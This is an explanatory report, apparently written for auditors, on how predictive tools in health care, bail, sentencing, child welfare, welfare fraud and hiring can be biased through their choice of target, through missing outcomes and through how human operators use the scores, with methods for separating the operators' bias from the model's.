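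Routine accuracy checks will not reveal that a model predicts the wrong variable. The auditor has to ask what decision the score informs, write down what an ideal model would predict for that decision, and compare this with what the model actually predicts. The people who use the software may not know what it predicts. In the playbook's example, a hospital team describes its software as predicting "risk", and only the developer's promotional material shows that it predicts cost.

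Obermeyer and colleagues then recommend a chart like the one that exposed the cost software. The auditor:

1. sorts people into bands by score;
2. calculates the average of the ideal target in each band, separately for each group;
3. plots one line per group, with confidence intervals;
4. tests the difference at the threshold where the decision changes.

If the lines separate, people with the same score have different needs.

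The data rarely include the ideal target, so the auditor should try several alternatives. If the same group is worse off under all of them, the finding does not depend on one debatable choice of target. If the results differ, the auditor should report each one.

The most useful outcomes for checking a model are those that the institution's own decisions did not shape. For the cost software, a blood pressure reading was better evidence of a patient's health than a bill. In another project, the team behind the playbook examined a triage system that ranked emergency patients partly by the resources they were likely to use. The team asked emergency doctors and nurses which conditions they would least want to miss, then searched the records for patients with those conditions. The system caught these conditions much more often in white patients than in Black patients.

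Even a blood pressure reading exists only for people who attend an appointment. The diabetes project therefore planned to send home testing kits to high-risk patients whom no doctor had tested. A lender could similarly approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. But a court could not reasonably release dangerous defendants just to collect data for an audit.

Coston proposes a statistical test for a more specific problem, a model that predicts race or gender as well as it predicts any legitimate outcome. The auditor recalibrates the model's scores separately for each outcome, measures the prediction errors, and tests whether the errors for race or gender are larger than those for the legitimate outcomes. Coston tried the test on a model that used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict law students' first-year grades. The model passed for gender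 but failed for race, even after retraining with a method meant to hide race.

The race result is hard to interpret because 93% of the students in the data were white. A model that gave everyone a 93% chance of being white would make small errors on average without learning anything about race. But the original model's scores correlated more strongly with race (0.39) than with first-year grades (0.22), which is a reason to investigate further. Coston treats failing the test as inconclusive and notes that passing it cannot confirm that the model captures the intended target. The cost software might have passed if the auditor had accepted cost as a legitimate outcome.

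### Putting limits on missing outcomes

When some outcomes are missing, an auditor can calculate the best and worst results that the missing outcomes could produce. Suppose a model scores 1,000 defendants in each of two groups, and judges detain some of them, so no one can see whether those defendants would have reoffended.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released, did not reoffend | 500 | 720 |
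| Of these, flagged by the model | 50 | 72 |
| Detained, flagged by the model | 200 | 60 |
| Detained, not flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate among those released | 10% | 10% |
| Lowest possible rate for the whole group | 8% | 9% |
| Highest possible rate for the whole group | 36% | 17% |

Among released defendants, the model appears to treat the two groups equally. To find the highest possible false positive rate for group A, the auditor assumes that none of the 200 flagged detainees would have reoffended and that all 100 unflagged ones would have. That gives 250 wrong flags among 700 people who would not have reoffended, or 36%. The opposite assumptions give the lowest possible rate, with 50 wrong flags among 600 people, or 8%. The ranges for the two groups overlap, so the auditor cannot tell from the records which group has the higher false positive rate.

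An auditor can narrow the ranges by making an assumption and defending it. Assuming that at least half of group A's flagged detainees would have reoffended lowers the highest possible rate to 25%. Auditors must also apply their assumptions consistently. When they compare a model's performance with the best that any model could achieve, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires them to make the same assumption about missing outcomes for both.

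Another option is to estimate each missing outcome from the known outcomes of people with similar records. Lenders call this "reject inference", as *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains. It gives a single figure instead of a range, but the figure can be wrong if the original decision-makers acted on something the records leave out. For example, a judge may have detained one of two defendants with identical files because of a threat made in court.

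### Should an audit question the objective?

In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue that checking the target is not enough, because an audit that starts after an institution has chosen a system's objective may certify an unequal policy. They call this "bias laundering". Even if no one intends to hide anything, a political choice about what to predict can become a technical target, pass a compliance check and reach the public with an audit's authority.

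They want auditors to establish who chose the objective, which alternatives those people considered and what would happen without automation. Auditors should also find out who controls the system, who benefits from it, who is harmed by its errors and who can contest its decisions. Their main example is the health-care software, but they overstate the effect a new target would have had. They attribute the rise to 46.5% to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but that figure comes from the simulation. The model retrained on chronic conditions reached 26.7%.

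One objection is that an auditor can't measure whether a model has the right target. Records can show whether equal scores correspond to equal needs, but not whether a hospital ought to put health before savings. Expertise in statistics also doesn't give an auditor the authority to decide what a welfare office is for. The playbook, which calls for auditors to define an ideal target, acknowledges that this target "embodies our value system".

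The reply is right about whether an objective is legitimate, but much of what Ragnedda and Ruiu ask for is a matter of fact. Contracts and minutes may show who chose a target and which alternatives they rejected. An auditor can also count the hours claimants spend appealing against wrong flags. An auditor who leaves the objective alone and measures errors only against the developer's target has accepted the developer's view of what matters, which is not a neutral position.

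Auditors can measure the effects of each possible prediction target and leave the choice to the people accountable for it. In the hospital's data, switching the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-scoring patients, while the highest-scoring group's share of total spending fell from 16.5% to 12.1%. To make that comparison, auditors need data on outcomes other than the developer's target, which a client paying for the audit may not provide.

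## How do the people who use a model's outputs change its bias?

A fairness measure that holds for a model's outputs may not hold for its operators' decisions unless they follow its advice strictly, as *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) points out. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 60% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants before trial. If judges accept 70% of these recommendations for Black defendants and 90% for white defendants, and release nobody else, they release 42% of Black defendants and 54% of white defendants. The tool meets demographic parity, but the judges' decisions have an impact ratio of 0.78. Operators can also make fairer decisions than the model would have made alone.

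### How operators change the result

Automation bias can lead operators to disregard evidence that an output is wrong. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) describe a flight-simulator experiment in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, although their instruments contradicted the checklist, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Some operators never look at the contrary evidence, while others see it and defer to the machine anyway. A recruiter who accepts every shortlist for either reason passes on its disparities in full. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) add that automation bias is hard to prove in a particular case, because often nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been.

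Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits one's beliefs about a group. A caseworker might immediately accept a fraud flag on a migrant's claim but look for an innocent explanation when the software flags a pensioner. Even if the flags were equally reliable for both groups, wrongly flagged migrants would be investigated more often than wrongly flagged pensioners.

Operators can also override outputs more often for one group without believing anything about that group. A judge who makes exceptions for defendants with steady jobs will help whichever group is more likely to have steady jobs. Decision records show the exceptions but rarely the motive, so an auditor may be unable to tell this from selective adherence.

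The same output can also mean different things to different readers. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes a Pennsylvania sentencing tool that scores defendants from 0 to 18 but doesn't show judges the score. They see "Additional Information" if the risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. A judge could read "Additional Information" as a hint that the defendant is safe enough for an alternative sentence, or as a warning, and could favour different readings for different groups. The judges Pruss interviewed mostly ignored it.

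Whoever sets the threshold for acting on a model's outputs affects the result before anyone reads one. Allegheny County, also in Pennsylvania, has a tool that rates children as low, medium or high risk when someone reports a concern about their welfare. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives the ratings for 2016 to 2018. If the county had investigated every child rated high and no others, it would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Including medium ratings would have raised the rates to 89.7% and 75.8% and cut the gap to 13.9 points, with no change to the model.

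Operators may also choose which cases to run through the model. Suppose two groups each file 1,000 honest claims, and fraud software wrongly flags 10% of the honest claims it checks from either group. If investigators submit 800 of one group's honest claims and 200 of the other's, the software will wrongly flag 80 claims from the first group and 20 from the second. Testing the model would not reveal this disparity, because its error rates are equal. Police officers make a similar choice when they decide whose photographs to search.

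### Do people copy a biased recommendation?

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) simulated a hiring tool so they could set its bias exactly. Their analysis covers 528 US adults from an online panel, who completed 1,526 screening scenarios for 16 occupations. Half the occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were poorly paid, such as usher.

In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, with names and club memberships that signalled their race. These four had similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him. In every remaining scenario, the participant had therefore picked two candidates from one group and one from the other.

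Participants made their first choice without AI, then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The moderately biased recommendations either copied or reversed the preferences that three real language models had shown in a screening simulation. With severe bias, the tool recommended both qualified candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant picked two white candidates and one other.

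| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favour white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favour the other group | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference without AI or with neutral AI. With moderately biased AI, their preferences were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. They resisted severely biased AI slightly, but still favoured the group it recommended 85% to 91% of the time. All the shifts under severe bias were significant, but three of the eight comparisons of moderately biased AI with no AI or neutral AI were not.

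Having a low opinion of the tool did little to protect people from its bias. When the tool severely favoured the other group, participants who rated its recommendations as poor still shifted their choices about 45 percentage points away from white candidates for well-paid jobs. Among those who considered the advice unimportant, severe bias shifted choices by only 4 points on average when it matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suspect that people notice a familiar bias more easily, and they treat these results as exploratory.

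The experiment also tested a possible remedy by having some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates and others take it afterwards. The test, which employers often use in bias training, measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for example, white faces share a key with high-status words. Participants who took it first made less stereotypical choices. Their preference for Black or Hispanic candidates was about 13 points higher for well-paid jobs, and their preference for Asian candidates was about 13 points lower for poorly paid jobs.

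The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. People's scores on the test did not predict their choices, so a different reminder about stereotypes might work as well. The effect did not depend significantly on what the tool recommended, so taking the test may have made people think less in stereotypes without making them less likely to follow a biased tool.

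The experiment probably shows AI's influence at close to its strongest. The candidates were almost equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the tool. No single CV contradicted its advice, and the bias was visible only in the pattern across candidates. Much of this behaviour therefore falls outside the usual definition of automation bias, though it would harm applicants just as much. The participants were not practising recruiters, all the candidates were men, and participants always made the choice without AI first. The researchers also dropped 429 scenarios because an early version of the tool recommended candidates in the wrong proportions.

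Candidates did differ in an earlier experiment, reported in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022). Online participants read eight short biographies and picked the four that belonged to people in a given occupation, such as surgeons rather than other physicians. Some had help from a neural network, others from a simpler model that relied on which words appeared in the biography. The screen looked the same with either model. The table shows the percentage of women correctly picked minus the percentage of men, so a positive figure favours women.

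| Occupation | People alone | Neural network alone | People with neural network | Word model alone | People with word model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | +9 | +11 | +3 | +23 | +15 |
| Surgeon | −6 | −7 | −3 | −16 | −16 |
| Teacher | +10 | +3 | +2 | +4 | +7 |

For paralegals, people and the neural network each favoured women, but together they showed no significant bias. With the word model, people took on its full bias towards male surgeons. They accepted 81% of its incorrect surgeon decisions, compared with 65% of the neural network's. The researchers suggest that people found the word model's choices easier to understand, but they did not test this. Even random recommendations widened the gap for surgeons to 13 points and narrowed the one for teachers to 3, so some of the differences may have little to do with the models. An auditor still could not have worked out the combined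 bias by testing the people and the model separately.

### Do people use the same advice differently for different groups?

*Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and AI (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), covers two experiments that Ben Green and Yiling Chen published in 2019. Online participants predicted whether defendants would miss court or face a new arrest before trial. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. They were also more likely to estimate a higher risk than the score when the defendant was Black.

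Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, repeated one version of the experiment with 220 participants. Each participant read a description that included the defendant's race, estimated the risk, saw the algorithm's score and could then revise the estimate. When the score was higher than their own estimate, participants moved 35% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants. When the score was lower, they moved 28% of the way for Black defendants and 31% for white defendants, a difference that was not quite significant. Participants again gave more weight to unfavourable advice when it concerned a Black defendant, but the earlier tendency to end up above the score more often for Black defendants did not reappear.

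This difference disappeared when Noti and Chen showed the score only in cases where it was likely to improve the estimate. Participants then moved their estimates about 80% of the way towards the score, compared with 32% when they saw it every time. When people follow advice this closely, they have little room to use it unequally, but their estimates take on more of the algorithm's own disparity. The algorithm had the largest racial disparity in the experiment, although race was not one of its inputs and the participants could see it.

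| Advice | False positive rate | Racial disparity index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0.094 |
| Always shown | 38% | 0.152 |
| Shown when likely to help | 23% | 0.145 |

The index combines the differences in errors that favour white defendants. Advice therefore reduced false alarms overall but made false alarms and missed cases, taken together, less equally distributed.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. In all three, people followed an algorithm no more than a human expert who gave equivalent advice. In the second, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This selective adherence did not appear when the researchers repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. The researchers suggest the civil servants were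 unusually alert to discrimination because the experiment came shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits that involved a discriminatory algorithm. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, so selective adherence among civil servants remains unproven.

Pruss summarises Alex Albright's study of court records from Kentucky, which adopted a risk tool to reform bail and help more people go home before trial. But total releases did not rise, and the racial gap grew. Judges overrode recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

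Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a tool that Virginia introduced to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges often departed from its recommendations, and they gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same risk score. They were more lenient with people who had jobs or spouses. The tool rated young defendants as high risk, and following its recommendations would have lengthened their sentences, but judges spared many of them. Judges' discretion therefore added a racial disparity and reduced an age disparity.

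Neither set of records proves prejudice. Judges see things that a score leaves out, some of which may be relevant. A score can also understate one group's risk, as low COMPAS scores did for Black defendants' risk of arrest, and a judge who had noticed this would depart from the scores differently for different groups. Whatever the judges' motives, an audit that examined only the scores from either state's tool would have missed how judges used them.

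### When people narrow the gap

In Allegheny County, call screeners decide which reported families to investigate, and for most reports they can disagree with the tool. Stapleton and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child to whom the tool gave a high rating.

| Decision-maker | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
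|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Screeners using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The gap between Black and white investigation rates was 10.8 points smaller when screeners used the tool than it would have been under the tool alone. The gap shrank only partly because screeners investigated fewer children, since the two rates were also proportionally closer. The white rate was 86% of the Black rate under the screeners and would have been 74% under the tool alone. According to the original study, as Pruss quotes it, the screeners reduced the gap by "making holistic risk assessments and adjusting for the algorithm's limitations".

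But the screeners' gap was almost the same before they started using the tool. They mostly kept the tool's disparity out of their decisions and did little to reduce their own. It is also unclear whether they made better decisions. In the first version of the analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than screeners using it. After the county supplied corrected data, the tool alone was 2 points less accurate. The racial gaps barely changed, so that finding is more reliable. Both versions measured accuracy by the outcomes that the tool was built to predict, and investigating a family can affect those outcomes.

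A model's output can also reduce bias in its operators' decisions. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which only some workers had access to an algorithm's risk score. Access reduced the racial gap in investigations among children with low scores. The researchers suggest that a low score prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on their expectations about Black families. The workers were also keen to treat families more equally, so the result may not hold at an agency with a different culture.

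Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, choose candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, software has recommended 100 candidates for each vacancy, and recruiters can check or skip these before running their own search. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). For each way of working, they divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men whom they contacted. For the AI alone, they assumed that recruiters had contacted its top candidates without checking them.

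| How the candidates were chosen | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the AI's list | 0.85 |
| – candidates they took from that list | 0.79 |
| – candidates they then found themselves | 0.88 |

Recruiters chose more evenly than the AI, and their choices became more even as they looked more closely. When they skipped the list, the ratio was 0.69 among candidates who appeared on their screens and 0.81 among those they contacted. Search results hid names, photographs and gender, but the AI may have learned from earlier years, when recruiters could see these details.

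Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together are fairest. The evidence for that is weaker, because recruiters chose which vacancies to use the AI for, often based on the industry and how hard the job was to fill. The AI's own ratio was 0.71 for the vacancies where recruiters checked its list. Since the average for all vacancies was 0.70, the ratio must have been about 0.68 for those they skipped. The AI's ratio therefore differed by roughly 0.03 between the two groups before recruiters did anything, and the advantage of combining recruiters and AI was only 0.04.

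These ratios also don't account for qualifications. Four in five electricians in the database are men, so a fair search for an electrician would find mostly men. Still, within 85% of job categories, recruiters contacted women at a lower rate than men. In childcare, where most of the CVs belong to women, the ratio was 0.73.

### What do the studies of judges add up to?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They find frequent overrides and no sign that judges rely on the tools too much. In Virginia, the tool's influence shrank over time. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Another review, of 21 articles, found little evidence that risk tools affect racial groups differently, but it also reported a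 shortage of good studies.

The best evidence is a randomised trial of 1,891 cases in which judges received a risk assessment for some decisions but not others. Judges followed the assessment's recommendations 70% of the time, but receiving an assessment made no significant difference to the rates of false positives or false negatives, either overall or by race and gender. The 70% agreement rate is weak evidence that the assessments influenced judges, because they might have made many of the same decisions without them.

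A trial of that size, split evenly, could reliably detect a change of about 6 percentage points in an outcome that affects 30% of people. It could have missed a smaller change, or a larger one confined to one racial group. The review also leaves out the Kentucky study, which provides one of the clearest examples of a tool that widened a racial gap. The evidence therefore counts against the idea that judges generally follow the recommendations of risk tools, but it doesn't rule out unequal use in particular courts.

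Sometimes operators ignore a tool, so its bias doesn't affect their decisions. Pruss interviewed 15 Pennsylvania judges, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Judges called the sentencing tool "useless" and "a waste of time", and the commission found in its own analysis that the tool had not affected sentences. Auditors who assumed judges would follow it would have measured a disparity that did not affect defendants.

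### When do people add, pass on or remove bias?

No study has compared these mechanisms under the same conditions, so any general answer is an inference from experiments and records that differ in many ways.

People seem most likely to pass on a model's bias when the cases look alike, time is short and the output names a specific choice. All three conditions applied to the participants who copied the simulated hiring tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on automated advice, and Jovchevski and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more on recommended actions than on supporting analysis. Seeing only one case at a time probably matters too, because a recruiter with a single shortlist cannot tell that the tool favours white candidates on three shortlists out of four.

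People seem to add bias only when they have some freedom to disagree with a tool and a reason to use that freedom unevenly. The reason may be a stereotype or fear of blame. If a judge releases someone on a tool's advice and that person commits a violent crime, the judge may face public anger, while a needless detention usually attracts no attention. A judge who also sees Black defendants as more dangerous would then have two reasons to reject advice to release them, which would fit the pattern in Kentucky. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that accountability reduces automation bias, but if blame works as suggested here, accountability could also make selective overrides more common.

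Operators probably need something the model lacks to remove bias. The screeners in Allegheny County could weigh a family's circumstances, and the Danish recruiters could search beyond the list. But extra information helps only if it is relevant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better bail decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which hardly predicted misconduct.

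If this reasoning is right, when an employer gives recruiters a ranked list of similar CVs and a few minutes to choose, most of the model's bias will probably reach the interview stage, even though they are free to disagree with the ranking.

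## How can an audit separate the operators' bias from the model's?

An auditor cannot tell from final decisions alone whether a disparity came from a model or from the people using it. If a welfare office investigates 14% of one group's claims and 24.5% of another's, its software may flag the second group more often, its caseworkers may act on that group's flags more often, or both. To separate these causes, the auditor needs records of both the flags and the caseworkers' decisions, and ideally some cases that caseworkers decided without seeing the software's output.

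### The records to ask for

For every case, including those the model did not flag, the auditor needs the person's group, the operator's identity and the following records:

| Record | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Score | Whether operators treat people with the same score alike |
| Recommendation | How often the model flags each group |
| What the operator saw, and when | Whether the output could have influenced the decision |
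| Decision | Whether the operator followed or overrode the recommendation |
| Stated reason | Whether the same reason leads to the same decision for each group |
| Time spent | Whether operators examine one group's cases less carefully |
| Later outcome | Whether the decision turned out to be right |

Databases often record the score but not what the operator saw on the screen. In Pennsylvania, for instance, the sentencing tool calculated a score that judges never saw, so comparing their sentences with the score would have been misleading. Operators' stated reasons can also mislead, because operators may write them after making up their minds.

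### Splitting the gap

Suppose the welfare office's model flags 20% of group A's claims and 30% of group B's. Caseworkers investigate 50% of the flagged claims from group A and 70% of those from group B. They also investigate 5% of unflagged claims from both groups. Each group's final rate is

(share flagged × action rate on flagged claims) + (share not flagged × action rate on unflagged claims)

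- Group A: 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 14%
- Group B: 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 24.5%

The Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, named after a demographer and two economists, splits this gap of 10.5 percentage points in two. One part comes from the difference in flags and the other from the difference in how caseworkers respond to them. To calculate each part, the auditor holds everything else at the average of the two groups:

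- Model's part: (0.30 − 0.20) × (0.60 − 0.05) = 5.5 points
- Operators' part: (0.70 − 0.50) × 0.25 = 5 points

Here 0.60 is the average action rate on flagged claims, 0.05 is the rate on unflagged claims and 0.25 is the average share flagged. If caseworkers had also treated unflagged claims differently, the operators' part would have an extra term.

Using averages is a convention, and other choices give different answers. If caseworkers treated everyone as they treat group A, the gap would shrink to 4.5 points, which suggests that they cause 6 points of it. If they treated everyone as they treat group B, the gap would shrink only to 6.5 points, suggesting that they cause 4. The answers differ because 2 points of the gap arise only from the combination of group B's extra flags and its higher action rate. An auditor should report the range as well as the average.

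The model's part also includes the effect of the threshold, even if a manager at the office chose it. The auditor can recalculate the flags at other thresholds to see how much that choice matters.

### Why the operators' part may not be bias

Flagged claims can have different scores. Suppose caseworkers see the scores and investigate 80% of flagged claims with a high score and 40% of those with a medium score, regardless of the claimant's group. If a quarter of group A's flagged claims have a high score and three-quarters of group B's do, the caseworkers will investigate 50% of group A's flagged claims and 70% of group B's. They treat claims with the same score alike, so the 5 points attributed to the operators come from the scores. Auditors should therefore compare the groups within narrow score bands instead of dividing cases only into flagged and unflagged.

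Even when two people have the same score, operators may have relevant information about them that the model lacks. Imai, Jiang and colleagues studied a Wisconsin court for *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The judge there had a police officer's sworn account of each arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes described the person's job, family and time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details of the arrest or criminal history. The risk tool used none of this. Judges may also have aims other than prediction, such as punishment or deterrence at sentencing.

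Extra information can also make decisions worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish useful facts from noise such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's fatigue. They describe a study in which a model trained to imitate judges' bail decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges, which suggests that judges often made worse decisions when they departed from their usual practice. An auditor can add facts from the case files to the comparison and see whether the gap remains. But if a police report is biased, adjusting for it will hide some of the bias.

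Missing outcomes also make it hard to check whether the operators were right, since an office that investigates 5% of unflagged claims learns little about the other 95%.

### Do outcomes reveal a double standard?

An outcome test compares how often decisions to act prove justified across groups. The idea, usually credited to the economist Gary Becker, is that operators who are quicker to suspect one group will pursue weaker cases against it. If 50% of investigations into group A find fraud but only 34% of those into group B do, caseworkers seem to be investigating group B on weaker evidence.

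This conclusion can be wrong, because the test compares averages, while a caseworker's standard determines only the weakest case worth investigating. The table gives three possibilities, where "risk" is the chance that a claim is fraudulent.

| Group and standard | Claims investigated | Share found fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| A, investigated at 20% risk or more | 100 at 30% risk, 100 at 70% | 50% |
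| B, investigated at 20% risk or more | 180 at 30% risk, 20 at 70% | 34% |
| B, investigated at 10% risk or more | 100 at 10% risk, 200 at 70% | 50% |

When caseworkers apply the same 20% risk threshold to both groups, the test suggests bias against group B because fewer of its investigated claims are very risky. When they use a lower threshold for group B, the test can miss the bias if group B has many high-risk claims, which raise the average risk of its investigated claims.

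A better test would compare only borderline cases. If an office assigns cases to caseworkers at random, the auditor can look at the additional claims that strict caseworkers investigate and lenient ones do not. Ideally, these claims would be borderline, but in one study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk. The test also needs a reliable measure of the outcome, and arrests may not be one.

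### Randomising who sees the output

The most direct way to measure a tool's influence is to show it to operators in some randomly chosen cases and not in others. Imai and colleagues did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment, which uses criminal history and age to score the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court. The trial covered 1,891 cases and found that the tool had no significant effect on judges' errors.

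A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and staff gave the judge a printout of the assessment only if the number was even. The percentages below are the shares of people who had to post cash bail, calculated from the trial's counts.

| | Assessment not shown | Assessment shown |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Women | 20.9% | 16.2% |
| Men | 26.4% | 28.2% |
| White | 23.4% | 25.0% |
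| Not white | 27.3% | 26.3% |

The column without the assessment gives the judge's own disparities, and the difference between the columns is the effect of showing the judge the assessment. With the assessment, the gap between men and women grew from 5.5 to 12.0 points, while the racial gap fell from 3.9 to 1.3. Imai and colleagues call the gender result suggestive and find no substantial effect on the racial gap. A simple 95% confidence interval for the change in the gender gap runs from a 2-point decrease to a 15-point increase, and the one for the racial gap runs from a decrease of about 11 points to an increase of 5. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether the tool changed racial disparities by a few points.

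*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) explains how randomisation also helps with missing outcomes. Nobody can know whether a person who had to post bail would have offended after signing a bond. But because cases were assigned at random, those with and without the assessment should contain the same share of people who would not have offended on a signature bond. With the assessment, 53.1% of people got a signature bond and had no new offence on record, compared with 52.4% without it. The share of people given unnecessary bail must therefore have been about 0.7 percentage points lower with the assessment, though the share itself is unknown in both groups. The share who got a signature bond and did offend was also lower with the assessment, at 21.3% compared with 22.4%. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

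Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations. Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement by less than 6 percentage points, from 69.9% of cases to 75.5%.

When judges and the tool disagreed, the tool was usually harsher. No cases had been left to the tool alone, so the researchers could only estimate a range for its error rates. They still found that following it automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, especially for people who were not white. Testing the tool by itself would therefore have overstated the actual harm to defendants.

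These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, all from one county. The same judge decided cases both with and without the assessment, so what the judge learned from the printouts could have affected the decisions made without them. Imai and colleagues assumed this did not happen and report evidence to support the assumption.

Randomly assigning operators to a model with or without a particular bias can show how far they pass that bias on. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no AI, some had a model that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers recorded participants'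 own preferences beforehand.

Without AI, participants favoured women and Germans. With the model that ignored gender, they no longer favoured women, and with the discriminatory model, they favoured men. Participants were no more likely to follow one model than the other, although the researchers had told them which one could lead them to discriminate.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair model to suit their discriminatory preferences, but those preferences affected choices just as strongly when there was no AI. The experiment therefore shows that people's existing bias persisted despite the advice, not that the advice gave them a new way to discriminate.

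### Testing operators with known cases

Auditors can also plant errors to see which ones operators catch. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) describes a similar method in airport-style X-ray screening. Software inserts fake threats into the images at unpredictable times, then tells the screeners which ones they found or missed.

To test caseworkers for bias, an auditor could add 200 fictitious claims with wrong fraud flags, half from each group, and make the evidence of honesty equally clear for both groups. If caseworkers clear 60 of group A's 100 claims and 45 of group B's, the difference is statistically significant (z = 2.1). The auditor must remove the fictitious claims before they trigger payments or investigations, and should never put false flags on real people's claims.

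An auditor can also give operators matched cases that differ only in the group signal and the model's output. The auditor prepares four versions of each claim, from group A or B and with or without a flag, and shows each caseworker only one version. Suppose caseworkers again investigate 5% of unflagged claims from both groups, 50% of flagged claims from group A and 70% from group B. A flag then raises the chance of investigation by 45 percentage points for group A and 65 for group B. Because the claims are otherwise identical, different scores or extra information can't explain the gap. But caseworkers may behave more carefully if they suspect a test.

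For real cases, the auditor can ask operators to record a judgment before they see the model's output. If caseworkers initially choose to investigate 30% of the flagged claims from each of two groups, but choose 50% from one and 70% from the other after seeing the flags, the disparity comes from how they respond to the flags. If they had already chosen 50% and 70% before seeing the flags, the flags did not cause the disparity.

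EDPS notes that delaying the output can reduce automation bias, so an audit that requires operators to make an initial judgment before seeing it may make them seem more independent than they normally are. The auditor can check this by using the delay in a random sample of cases and comparing the final decisions with those made in the usual way. The method does not suit urgent work.

### A scoring fault as a natural experiment

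A fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool gave researchers a test they could not ethically have set up. The tool's scores run from 1 to 20, but some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, so call screeners saw scores that were too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the scores they saw with the scores the tool should have shown, using data on 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

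If a child's predicted risk of removal from home was high enough, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to reject it. Screeners sent 66% of the calls with this label for investigation, but only 57% of the calls labelled by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, and about 30% of the rest. Investigators opened cases for more than half of the underestimated calls they investigated, compared with 15% of the other calls they investigated.

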